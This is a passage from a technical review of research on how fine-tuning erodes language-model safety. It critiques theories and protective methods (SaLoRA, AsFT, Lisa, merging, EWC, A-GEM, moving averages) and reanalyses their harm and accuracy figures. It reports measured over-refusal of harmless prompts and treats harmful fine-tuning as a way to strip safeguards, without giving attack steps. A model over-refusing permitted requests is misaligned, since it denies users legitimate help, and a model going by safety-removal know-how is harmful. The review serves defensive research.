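*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, by Springer and colleagues, comes closest to arguing that the loss of safety is unavoidable. It addresses the puzzle of why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety at all. If safety depends on only a few directions among billions, a random change to the weights would almost always miss them, so such fine-tuning should do almost no harm.

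Near the starting weights $\theta_0$, the paper approximates the damage to safety from a change $\Delta\theta$ as

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly each direction affects the model's answers to safety prompts. Training follows the gradient $g$ of the task loss, and after a short time $t$ the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0 = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + \dots$$

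The first term is the initial direction of training. Projection methods try to keep this direction away from the sensitive directions. The second term arises because the gradient changes as the weights move, and it can point in a sensitive direction even when the first term doesn't.

The theory requires three conditions at the starting weights: the sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, the initial gradient almost misses them, and the second term has a component of strength at least $\gamma$ along them. The weights then drift into the sensitive directions in proportion to $t^2$, where $t$ is the training time. Since damage grows with the square of the drift, it grows in proportion to $t^4$, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by sixteen. This could explain why safety sometimes seems to hold for a while and then collapse.

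This is guaranteed only for a task that meets all three conditions, during an early stretch of training, when nothing corrects the drift. Springer and colleagues themselves propose methods that track the sensitive directions as they move. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach et al., 2026) reports that a repair method using curvature reduced harmful responses while keeping task performance. The theory also relates damage to training time, not to how much the model has learned, so it can't predict how safe models trained with two different methods will be when they have learned the same amount.

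The proof also has a problem. The quadratic formula for damage has an error that can be as large as $t^3$, and the proof subtracts this error from a term of order $t^4$. For small $t$ the error is larger than the term, so the lower bound doesn't follow as written. A more careful treatment of the error might still prove the $t^4$ growth, but for now it is better to treat it as a plausible prediction.

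The evidence for the conditions is incomplete. To show that sensitivity is concentrated, Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ from 100 safe replies after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. A matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so a good deal of concentration was guaranteed. They did not measure $\gamma$ for language models because it takes too much computation, so they measured how much the finished weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap generally separated harmful datasets from harmless ones, except for one set of Alpaca examples chosen to damage safety. With LoRA, it did not clearly separate them.

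Their harmfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5, vary more than claims of inevitability would suggest. After LoRA training on 100 school maths problems, Qwen3-1.7B went from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama-3.2-3B went from 1.11 to 1.10. The scores come without any measure of maths ability, so the Llama model may have learned very little.

### The same error drives learning and safety loss

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how one training step changes $S$, the probability that a model gives a safe reply. In the simplest case, where a reply is a single token, the result is

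$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,S(1-S)\,(\pi^+-\pi^-)^\top K\,(p-\pi).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi$ is the model's current probabilities and $p$ is those in the training data. The model's probabilities among safe replies alone are $\pi^+$, and among unsafe replies alone $\pi^-$. The matrix $K$ describes how much training on one output affects the others. The full version sums similar terms over every position in a reply, and its $K$ links the training prompts to the safety prompts.

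The last factor, $p-\pi$, is the model's prediction error on the training data, which also drives it to learn the task. If the data already match what the model would write, this factor is zero, and to a first approximation the model neither learns the task nor loses safety. That fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that a model fine-tuned on its own answers stayed much safer than one trained on human-written answers.

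But this theory, too, implies only that learning may reduce safety, because the effect also depends on $K$. If training on maths barely changes the probabilities that separate safe replies from unsafe ones, a large prediction error can produce a lot of learning with little change in safety. If the training data favour safe replies, $S$ can even rise.

Huang and colleagues split the formula into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's existing behavior. The rebound is stronger when the safe replies are more uniform. In the simplest version, where training on one output doesn't affect the others, the pull away from safety is about ten times as strong for a model with a single fixed refusal as for one with ten equally likely refusals. In their experiments, models trained on narrower sets of refusals did lose safety faster when starting from the same safety rate,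 even when the later training data were the harmless Alpaca instructions.

The main assumption is that the relative pattern in $K$ stays about the same throughout fine-tuning. This is more believable for small updates than for long training runs, and Huang and colleagues say its validity at industrial scale is unclear. They used very low learning rates on base models that they had given only brief safety training, and they couldn't measure the two forces directly. Their safety experiments also didn't track learning on a separate useful task.

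Their theory shows how a model can change while its safety score $S$ stays the same. Probability can shift between safe replies, or between unsafe ones, without affecting $S$. They trained Gemma-2-2B to give safe replies, then trained it on unsafe ones until its safety rate returned to its starting value. In one run, the earlier safe replies were still more likely than before any of this training, with an average log-probability per token of −1.04, compared with −1.38 originally. Models with more of the earlier safety training also became safe again faster when that training resumed, although their safety rates were nearly identical when it did.

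## What the papers proposing protective methods report

Only experiments, not theory, can show whether a particular method protects safety or merely limits learning. The papers that propose protective methods vary a lot in how much of this experimental evidence they report. Six papers, covering several kinds of method, show the range. They are a chosen sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common any reporting practice is in the whole literature.

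Papers on harmful fine-tuning, where some of the user's examples may be harmful, usually report task accuracy alongside harmfulness, which is to their credit. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) describes this as common practice, though some papers use a test of general ability instead of task accuracy. All six papers report performance on the new task for at least some of their experiments.

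### How the methods work

Two of the methods restrict the LoRA update. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, multiply the output of the trainable matrices by a fixed matrix

$$C = I - UU^\top,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the 32 main directions of a layer's output on about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies. The trained part of the layer then can't write into those directions. They derived $C$ from a minimisation problem that has a trivial solution, $C=0$. That would leave the safety directions untouched and also make the LoRA addition useless, so they ruled it out by restricting the form of $C$.

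Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, subtract the weights of a model's unaligned version from those of its aligned version and call the difference the alignment direction. They then penalise the part of the update $\Delta W$ that is orthogonal to it:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|C_\perp \Delta W\|^2.$$

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training on safety data and on the user's data. A penalty of $\frac{\rho}{2}\|w-w_t\|^2$ keeps the weights $w$ near $w_t$, their values at the end of the previous phase. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes normally and then interpolates between the starting model and the fine-tuned one.

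Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, borrow six methods from continual learning. Among these, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to important weights, A-GEM alters any update that would raise the loss on stored safety examples, and DER trains the model to reproduce its original outputs on stored safety prompts.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, train on only some of the examples in each batch. They discard examples with unusually high or low loss, measure the gradient that each remaining example produces, and keep the 20% of the batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. They argue that examples with large gradients pull the model back toward its behaviour before safety training.

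Other methods change the safety training that comes before fine-tuning. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds a term that limits how much a simulated harmful update would help the model learn harmful answers, and reports lower harmfulness with downstream performance maintained. These methods leave the protected and unprotected models with different weights at the start of fine-tuning, so each model's gain has to be measured from its own starting score.

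### What the results include

The table covers the main experiments in each of the six papers.

| Paper | Scores on the new task | Starting model's task score | Variation in plain fine-tuning | Variation in the method | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, *SaLoRA* | For commonsense questions, not for Alpaca | Not given | Three LoRA ranks | Three LoRA ranks | None reported |
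| Yang and colleagues, *AsFT* | Yes | Not given | Five dataset sizes | Range of penalty strengths | None reported |
| Huang and colleagues, *Lisa* | Yes | Described as nearly zero | Five dataset sizes | Range of penalty strengths and step splits | None reported |
| Farn and colleagues | Yes | Given | Choice of checkpoint, dropout, weight decay | Nine merging weights | Three, averaged |
| Alssum and colleagues | Yes | Not given | None | One setting for most methods | None reported |
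| Bach and colleagues | Yes, mainly as an average of three tasks | Not given | Three gradient-clipping limits | Four selection ratios, on one model | Three, with the spread |

Only Farn and colleagues report enough information to check whether the starting model had room to improve on each task. None of the six teams varied the learning rate of plain fine-tuning in their main experiments, although the learning rate is one of the simplest alternative explanations for a good safety score.

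The lack of repeated runs also means that a reader can't safely interpret a difference of two or three points in results like these. Huang and colleagues give two figures for Lisa's accuracy on school maths, 17.9% and 14.3%, in what appears to be the same setting. Yang and colleagues list one rival method's harmfulness under the same condition as 27.2% in one table and 17.2% in another, which may be a misprint.

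### Why one pair of scores is not a trade-off curve

One task score and one harmfulness rate give only one point on a trade-off curve, both for the protective method and for the plain fine-tuning it has to outperform.

*Lisa* reports results for models fine-tuned to label the sentiment of film reviews, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the training data. With 5,000 examples, plain fine-tuning reached 94.95% accuracy and a harmfulness rate of 51.6%. Lisa reached 94.84% and 40.2%, an improvement of 11.4 points in harmfulness. But plain fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples reached 95.07% accuracy with 44.7% harmfulness. Using less data therefore achieved more than half of Lisa's apparent benefit, probably in part because the smaller set contained 100 harmful examples instead of 500. Lisa's harmfulness rate was still 4.5 points lower, though this comparison is based on single runs.

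This can happen easily when a task is simple, because accuracy reaches its maximum early but further training still changes the model. Two models with 95% accuracy may have had very different amounts of training.

Yang and colleagues come closer to a curve of harmfulness against accuracy, since they varied the strength of the AsFT penalty, $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ increased, harmfulness fell while accuracy on sorting news stories stayed about the same, until $\lambda$ passed 10 and accuracy dropped. At the default setting, averaged over five levels of harmful data, AsFT had 83.8% accuracy and 4.1% harmfulness, against 83.3% and 21.5% for plain fine-tuning. On school maths, AsFT solved 26.0% of problems with 14.4% harmfulness, while plain fine-tuning solved 23.8% with 56.0% harmfulness.

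These scores make it unlikely that AsFT worked only by learning less than the plain run. But the penalty also raised task accuracy, which may mean that the plain run was overtrained, since it made ten passes over 1,000 examples. The comparison doesn't include a gentler plain run, which might have been both more accurate and safer.

It is also unclear how much the choice of direction contributes. Yang and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.0006 between the alignment direction and the updates produced by harmful data. If the alignment direction is a single direction in weight space, almost all of such an update is orthogonal to it, and the AsFT penalty is close to an ordinary penalty on the size of the update. They also tested a penalty on the alignment direction itself, and harmfulness stayed high, as would be expected if that penalty restrains almost nothing. A more informative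 control would penalise the whole update and compare the two methods at equal accuracy.

### Working with a missing starting score

Without the starting model's task score $A_0$, a reader can't calculate the share of gain kept. But the other two scores still put a limit on it. If the protected model's score $A_m$ is below the plain model's score $A_p$, and fine-tuning improved the plain model, then

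$$\frac{A_m-A_0}{A_p-A_0} \le \frac{A_m}{A_p},$$

because subtracting the same amount from the top and bottom of a fraction below one makes it smaller.

In the experiments by Alssum and colleagues on harmless coding data, plain fine-tuning solved 20.7% of the test problems and EWC solved 8.5%. EWC therefore kept at most 41% of plain fine-tuning's gain, and less if the starting model could already solve some of the problems. Without the coding score, its harmfulness rate of 8.7%, against 46.4% for plain fine-tuning, would look like strong protection. On school maths, with the same training settings, EWC solved 23.8% of problems, close to plain fine-tuning's 24.8%, but its harmfulness rate was 44.8%. Of these two tasks, EWC kept harmfulness fairly low only on the one it learned badly.

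A-GEM did much better. It matched the plain model's coding score of 20.7%, with a harmfulness rate of 0.4%. The missing starting score matters less here, because a protected model that scores as high as the plain one has kept all of the gain, whatever its size. But A-GEM uses safety examples during fine-tuning, and the experiment did not include a run that just mixed the same examples into the training data.

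The same reasoning supports SaLoRA, with one complication. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on commonsense questions and tested it on eight sets of them. They compared SaLoRA with PiSSA, an unprotected variant of LoRA that starts from different initial values. With LoRA matrices of rank 64, average accuracy was almost equal, at 65.7% for SaLoRA and 65.9% for PiSSA, but SaLoRA produced 0.7% harmful replies and PiSSA 10.1%.

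SaLoRA also beat ordinary LoRA on accuracy at every rank. But at rank 32, its entire lead came from one of the eight tests, HellaSwag, where SaLoRA scored 47.6% and LoRA 31.1%. If the starting model already scored well above 31% on that test, SaLoRA may have kept an ability that LoRA damaged, without learning anything extra.

Li and colleagues also tried SaLoRA without the starting values they compute from the task data. It then learned less well than ordinary LoRA, and they suggest that the fixed safety matrix makes training harder. They report no task score for their comparison on Alpaca, where SaLoRA cut harmful replies from 23.7% to 3.5%.

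### Equal task scores with very different safety

Farn and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between models that learned their task equally well. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations between patients and doctors, then scored its answers by their similarity to real doctors' replies. They measured harmfulness on the 520 requests in AdvBench and the 330 in HEx-PHI, the set Qi and colleagues used.

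| Model | Medical score | Harmful on AdvBench | Harmful on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.5242 | 0.00% | 1.22% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.5711 | 30.06% | 38.85% |
| With weight decay | 0.5740 | 23.33% | 32.22% |
| With dropout | 0.5744 | 22.31% | 31.41% |
| Linear merging | 0.5738 | 0.32% | 4.06% |
| SLERP merging | 0.5789 | 5.76% | 24.26% |

The linearly merged model gained 106% as much as the plain model and avoided 99% of the safety loss on AdvBench and 92% on HEx-PHI. Models trained with weight decay and dropout, which are standard ways to limit overfitting, had nearly the same medical score as the merged model but gave far more harmful replies, so a failure to learn can't explain the difference.

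SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, scored slightly higher on the medical task but was much less safe. This doesn't necessarily make it a worse way to merge, because Farn and colleagues chose each method's merging weight by its task score on held-out data, so the two merged models may be at different points on similar curves. Across a range of merging weights, their plotted results generally form smooth curves, with less harmfulness than the other methods at similar task scores.

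The medical score measures similarity to a doctor's reply, so a model can raise it by copying the doctor's style. But merging also worked on a reasoning test with right and wrong answers, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 24.2% to 65.9% with plain fine-tuning and to 67.0% with merging. The model's harmfulness on HEx-PHI rose from 9.1% to 17.9% with plain fine-tuning but only to 12.3% with merging, so merging avoided 63% of the increase.

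Farn and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and task, and not all are this informative. In four of them, plain fine-tuning reduced harmfulness on HEx-PHI or left it within about half a point of its starting value, so there was almost no increase to prevent. In another, the share of gain kept is a meaningless 2,870%, because plain fine-tuning raised Llama-3's score on using software tools by only 0.001.

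For Gemma-2-2B on the medical task, the share of the fine-tuning gain that merging kept depends heavily on the reference model. Plain fine-tuning raised the score only slightly, from 0.5151 to 0.5254, so the merged model needed a score of just 0.5243 to keep 89% of the gain. Fine-tuning with weight decay reached 0.5594, and merging kept only 21% of that larger gain.

### Safety kept by not learning the maths

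In one *Lisa* experiment, the model stayed safe because it failed to learn. Huang and colleagues varied the split of each 1,000-step training cycle between safety data and the user's data, and applied the penalty on movement throughout. The user's data were school maths problems, with a tenth of them replaced by harmful examples.

| Steps on safety data / user's data | Harmfulness rate | Maths accuracy |
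|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 0 | 33.8% | 4.3% |
| 900 / 100 | 35.5% | 18.7% |
| 500 / 500 | 35.4% | 17.3% |
| 100 / 900 | 34.9% | 14.3% |
| 0 / 1,000 | 34.0% | 4.2% |

The model in the last row trained on the user's data at every step and solved 4.2% of the maths problems, about the same as the 4.3% solved by the model in the first row, which never trained on a maths problem. Their harmfulness rates are also almost the same, whereas plain fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B gave 52.3% harmfulness and 22.1% accuracy. The penalty avoided nearly all of the safety loss because it stopped the model from learning almost anything. Huang and colleagues recognised this and explained that the penalty was holding the model near its starting point.

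When the model was trained on sentiment labels instead of maths, it reached 86% accuracy under the same penalty without safety data. That task may require little more than learning to answer with one of two words. A researcher who tunes a penalty on an easy task therefore can't assume that it will permit learning elsewhere, because the same setting can almost completely block learning on another task.

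The full method, which takes 100 steps on safety data for every 900 on the user's data, gives up less of the maths gain. If we take 4.3% as the starting accuracy, Lisa kept either 56% or 76% of the gain from plain fine-tuning, depending on which of its two reported scores is right. With the smaller OPT-2.7B, it solved 2.4% of problems against 6.6% for plain fine-tuning, so it kept at most 36% of the gain. With Mistral-7B, it solved more problems than plain fine-tuning (28.0% against 24.3%) and had lower harmfulness (36.7% against 46.9%).

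Learning little of the fine-tuning task doesn't guarantee safety either. In Huang and colleagues' sentiment-task experiments, models trained with EWC averaged only 18.2% accuracy, against 95.3% for plain fine-tuning and 94.8% for Lisa. Their average harmfulness was 42.9%, lower than plain fine-tuning's 48.3% but higher than Lisa's 39.6%.

### Results that can't be judged

Bach and colleagues tested gradient selection carefully, using three models, three random seeds and a control that trained on randomly chosen examples. They trained each model on four datasets in order: general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harmfulness rate was 36.7% with plain fine-tuning, 31.1% with random examples and 10.2% with gradient selection. On Llama-3.1-8B the rates were 44.2%, 31.9% and 18.3%, so random selection alone accounted for almost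 half of the reduction.

The papers don't report how well the starting models did on the tasks. Immediately after the maths stage, Qwen3-4B solved 69.9% of problems with gradient selection and 76.6% with plain fine-tuning. If the model began at 40%, it kept most of the gain with gradient selection, but if it began at 70%, it learned nothing with that method. If it began above 77%, plain fine-tuning made it worse and there was no gain to keep. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 24% of the problems after training on them, although Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured 45.9% for a Llama-3.1-8B model before fine-tuning, in a different set-up.

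For the two later tasks, the scores from the preceding stage can serve as starting scores. They give the following gains, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Plain fine-tuning | Random examples | Gradient selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 1.1 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, medical | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading | 2.5 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
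| Llama-3.1-8B, reading | 14.2 | 16.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, reading | 2.8 | 5.0 | 8.8 |

All three models learned the least about medicine with gradient selection. On Qwen3-4B, its gain was only about a tenth of the plain model's. But it produced the largest gains in reading comprehension on both Qwen models. The main safety results are averages over all four stages of training, so there is no separate harmfulness rate to compare with each gain.

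The main task score makes this harder to see. Bach and colleagues average accuracy on maths, medicine and reading after each of the last three stages, so the score combines new learning with retention of earlier learning. Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1% with gradient selection and 54.2% with plain fine-tuning, mostly because the plainly fine-tuned model lost much of its maths ability during the medical stage. When they varied the share of examples kept, the strictest selection gave the lowest harmfulness and the highest average score. That could happen if the average depends mostly on how well a model keeps abilities it already had.

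To test whether large gradients do damage simply by moving the model too far, they capped gradient size. This helped only slightly, lowering harmfulness on Qwen2.5-7B to 31.2% at best. But their optimiser, AdamW, already scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so a cap may have little effect on how far the model moves. Lowering the learning rate would be a more direct test.

### Harmless data and harmful data

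Many of the best-looking results come from datasets with harmful examples mixed in. Without those examples, there was sometimes no safety loss to prevent. On clean sentiment data, the harmfulness rate was 34.6% with plain fine-tuning and 34.9% with Lisa. On clean news data, it was 2.4% with plain fine-tuning and 1.6% with AsFT. On these tasks, both methods therefore help mainly by resisting harmful examples. This is useful to a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, but it differs from keeping a model safe while it learns from harmless data.

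Alssum and colleagues found a large loss of safety after fine-tuning on harmless data. Plain fine-tuning on school maths gave a harmfulness rate of 66.0%. They had safety-trained the base version of Llama-2-7B themselves on 10,000 examples, and its safety may have been more fragile than that of a commercial chat model. On the same clean maths data, DER had a harmfulness rate of 0.5% and solved 22.0% of 500 problems, against 24.8% for plain fine-tuning. That gap is only 14 problems and might disappear in repeated runs.

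### Benchmarks with a common set-up

Hossain and colleagues examined 24 protective methods and found that more than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used. Their benchmark, SafeTuneBed, tests methods on the same seven fine-tuning tasks, with 0%, 5% or 30% harmful data. They used it to test plain LoRA, Lisa, SafeLoRA and Vaccine, which hardens a model during its safety training.

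In the common set-up, Lisa's attack success rate was 18.6% with 30% harmful data mixed into Alpaca, against 38.5% for plain LoRA. On harmless data, however, Lisa's rate reached 39% on some tasks, while the rates for LoRA and Vaccine ranged from 12% to 25%.

Hossain and colleagues measured usefulness with MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rather than with the seven tasks they trained the models on. MMLU accuracy stayed at about 46% for both LoRA and Lisa, which is evidence that the models retained what they knew before fine-tuning, not that they learned the seven tasks.

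*TamperBench* (2026) covers a different group of methods. It re-implements seven that act during safety training, including Booster, and tests them under both harmless and harmful fine-tuning, using standard measures of safety and usefulness.

The experiments by Alssum and colleagues also serve as a small benchmark, and they measure performance on the new tasks. Besides the six continual-learning methods, they tested Lisa, SafeLoRA and SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the training data. When a tenth of the coding data was harmful, DER and SafeInstr each solved 19.5% of the coding problems, slightly below the 20.1% for plain fine-tuning. The harmfulness rate was 1.7% for DER, 7.2% for SafeInstr and 86.9% for plain fine-tuning. The model trained with DER also refused 16.1% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 0.9% for plain fine-tuning.

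## Learning rate, batch size and weight averaging as rival explanations

Plain fine-tuning with better settings might have matched some of these protective methods. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned safety-trained models on harmless data, without safety examples or a protective method, and looked for training settings that kept the models safe. They concluded that poor settings cause much of the safety loss that other researchers report. If they are right, many protective methods have only outperformed poorly tuned baselines.

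### Tuning the plain run

Their main model was Llama-2-7B-Chat. They repeated the search for good settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and added Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and a 3-billion-parameter Phi-3 model for later comparisons. The training data were mostly Alpaca and Dolly, a set of about 14,400 instructions with answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. They measured safety with the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, counting a reply as unsafe unless it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot" or "illegal". They measured utility with MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations that GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10.

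For Llama-2, Kim and colleagues tried batch sizes from 16 to 256, learning rates from $1\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, and up to 20 steps of gradient accumulation. Accumulation adds up the gradients of several batches before each update, so it works much like a larger batch. Larger batches, lower learning rates and more accumulation can also reduce learning. One epoch on Dolly has about 900 updates at a batch size of 16 but only 56 at 256. Kim and colleagues trained the gentler runs for more epochs to compensate, and they report similar MT-Bench scores with fewer unsafe replies.

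The table shows results for Llama-2 on Dolly. Rehearsal mixes stored safety examples into the training data, and the L2 penalty discourages large changes to the weights.

| Method | Uses safety data | MT-Bench | Attack success | Judge's harm score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No | 4.46 | 15.96% | 1.594 |
| Plain fine-tuning, best settings | No | 4.89 | 4.62% | 1.338 |
| Moving average of weights, 0.25 | No | 4.33 | 2.70% | 1.024 |
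| Moving average of weights, 0.4 | No | 3.29 | 0.00% | Not given |
| L2 penalty | No | 3.81 | 14.42% | Not given |
| Rehearsal | Yes | 4.30 | 4.81% | 1.421 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 3.81 | 0.58% | Not given |

Tuning alone cut the number of unsafe replies from 83 to 24, about the same number as with rehearsal. The moving average cut it to 14, only ten fewer than the tuned run, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

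The benefit of tuning looks smaller on other measures. Tuning cut the plain run's unsafe replies by 71% when counted by keyword, but it cut the judge's harm score by only 43%, measured from the scale's minimum of 1. On WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests, attack success fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%, and the rate of toxic text on another test rose slightly. Kim and colleagues appear to have chosen the best settings using the same AdvBench requests they report results on, which would make the tuned run look better on that test.

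### Where the 16% came from

Kim and colleagues say they reduced the rate of unsafe replies, "originally stated as 16%", to below 5%. The 16% matches the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues reported for Llama-2 after training on Alpaca, but Qi and colleagues used a different test, with their own requests and judge. When they tested the same fine-tuned model on AdvBench with keyword matching, it gave unsafe replies only 5.2% of the time. Kim and colleagues' plain Alpaca run scored 18.46% on AdvBench and their tuned run scored 8.08%. So on AdvBench, Qi and colleagues' run, which followed the official recipe, was already safer than Kim and colleagues' tuned run.

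Batch size probably explains much of this. Kim and colleagues describe their default settings as those of Qi and colleagues, but they trained with 8 examples on each of two processors, while Qi and colleagues used batches of 128 for Alpaca. In a small sweep of their own, Qi and colleagues found these harmfulness rates on their 330 requests after one epoch:

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
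|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

The worst settings produced almost three times as much harm as the best, so settings matter. But even the best left the rate of harm at 15.8%, compared with 0.3% before fine-tuning. The sweep also included no measure of learning, and the runs with a batch size of 16 made eight times as many updates as those with 128.

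The training data matter as well. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 15,000 and 50,000 examples from ORCA, a set of instructions with detailed explanations, attack success was 0% and 0.19%. They seem to have used the same default settings that damaged safety when they trained on Dolly and Alpaca. If so, poor settings can't be the whole explanation. ORCA resembled safety data more than Dolly and Alpaca did, but all three similarities were so low that Kim and colleagues doubted this could account for the difference.

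### MT-Bench measures the wrong thing here

The case for tuning depends on the claim that the gentler runs learned as much as the plain run, which is supported by their MT-Bench scores. Kim and colleagues don't give the starting model's score, but Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 6.27 on the public leaderboard, which Qi and colleagues cite. Every fine-tuned version of the model in the main comparisons scored lower, between 3.03 and 5.38.

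The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the leaderboard used GPT-4 as the judge and Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o. But GPT-4o would have to score almost a point lower than GPT-4 for even their best run to count as an improvement, and 1.8 points lower for the plain Dolly run. More likely, fine-tuning made the models worse at MT-Bench. If so, there is no gain to keep, and a high score shows that a model has retained its old conversational ability.

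This is also what one would expect from the data. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, gives LLaMA-7B a score of 2.74 and Alpaca-7B, the same model after training on Alpaca, 4.54. For a model that has never learned to follow instructions, MT-Bench does measure what Alpaca teaches. But Llama-2-7B-Chat starts well above 4.54, so learning to answer like Alpaca may lower its score. Dolly's answers may lower it further. A copy of the leaderboard, *leaderboard table 20230802* (2023), lists Dolly-V2-12B at 3.28, though that model is built on a different and older base. Qi and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 Turbo fall from 8.00 to 6.68 after training on Alpaca, and said this was to be expected because the original model had been trained better.

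A good utility score could therefore mean that a model learned less from fine-tuning. On Alpaca, the moving average scored 5.38 and plain fine-tuning scored 4.98, which Kim and colleagues count in favour of the moving average. The same scores would result if the averaged model had stayed closer to the original model.

Their sweep on Llama-3.2-1B also suggests that MT-Bench can't detect a failure to learn. It included a learning rate of $2\times10^{-8}$, a thousand times lower than their default. Their optimiser, AdamW, usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, so 900 updates would shift a weight by about 0.00002 at most. The model can hardly have learned anything from Dolly in an epoch at that rate, yet they describe utility as similar across the sweep.

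The paper also gives two MT-Bench scores for what looks like the same plain Dolly run, 3.88 in one table and 4.46 in another, although attack success is identical in both. The 0.58 gap is more than four times the difference between plain fine-tuning and the moving average, and almost as large as the utility loss the paper attributes to A-GEM.

One result supports their claim without relying on MT-Bench. At a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, training for more epochs lowered attack success from 15.56% to 8.56%. A model shouldn't learn less from the same data by seeing it more often. The general quality of the replies also held steady or improved, which counts against the explanation Qi and colleagues suspected in their own experiments, that overfitting had spoiled the harmful answers. Measuring each model's loss on held-out Dolly answers would have been a direct way to compare how much the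 runs had learned.

### How the moving average works

An exponential moving average keeps a second copy of the model's weights alongside the ones in training. The copy begins as the starting model. After each update, the procedure moves it part of the way toward the newly trained weights $\theta_t$:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t.$$

After training, the developer uses the copy $\bar\theta$ and discards the trained weights. A larger $\eta$ makes the copy change more slowly. Kim and colleagues argue that the copy remains safe because it still contains some of the original model.

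But with $\eta = 0.25$ the copy contains very little of the starting model. The starting model's share is 25% after one update, 6.25% after two, and about 0.1% after five. An epoch on Dolly takes at least 900 updates. By then the last three sets of trained weights make up more than 98% of the copy, and three consecutive sets hardly differ. The formula as published should therefore give almost the same model as plain fine-tuning, and it's hard to see how it could cut 83 unsafe replies to 14. One of the methods Joshi and colleagues test also uses a moving average, but its copy keeps 95% or 99% of its old value at each update. At 99%, the starting model still makes up 37% of the copy after 100 updates.

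The experiments may have used a different procedure, since Kim and colleagues also describe their method as applying momentum "to the original model parameters during updates". If the code mixed the starting weights back into the model at every update and then trained on from the mixture, giving them a 25% share would hold the model within about three updates' worth of its starting point. That would be an extreme failure to learn. It would fit the finding that averaging less often protects less, since attack success was 12.12% when they averaged every five updates and 12.69% when they averaged every ten. But a model held so close to its start should have an MT-Bench score near the starting model's, and the averaged models scored far below 6.27, so neither reading fits all the results.

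The value of $\eta$ is uncertain too. The set-up description gives 0.1, but the table comparing values lists the 2.70% result under 0.25 and doesn't include 0.1.

### Safer models that answer less well

With $\eta = 0.4$, attack success fell to zero and the MT-Bench score to 3.29. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that heavy averaging interferes with learning the new task, and they say much the same about A-GEM, which reached 0.58% attack success at a utility of 3.81. They may be right, but these scores can't establish this, because a model that had learned nothing should score about the same as the starting model. A score of 3.29 suggests that the model became worse at conversation, and poor answers may account for some of its perfect safety score.

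Kim and colleagues also tested their models on harmless prompts worded like attempts to get around a model's safeguards. For models trained on Dolly, each cell shows attack success on AdvBench, then the score on these harmless prompts.

| Model | Plain | Plain, best settings | A-GEM | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 16.0% / 80.5 | 4.6% / 74.8 | 0.6% / 67.6 | 2.5% / 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% / 88.6 | 13.3% / 80.0 | 2.5% / 78.6 | 3.1% / 87.6 |
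| Phi-3 3B | 49.0% / 82.9 | 18.3% / 77.6 | 4.6% / 76.7 | 1.5% / 78.6 |

Tuning lowered scores on harmless prompts by five to nine points, and A-GEM lowered them by up to thirteen. Part of the improvement in safety may therefore come from models refusing more requests of every kind. But the starting models may have been just as cautious, in which case the tuned runs only preserved that caution. Again, the paper doesn't report the starting scores that would settle this.

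The moving average did best overall, with almost no loss on harmless prompts for Llama-2 and Qwen. On WildJailbreak, however, its attack success rate with Qwen was 70.6%, worse than the tuned plain run's 66.7%.

### Distance, noise and other restraints

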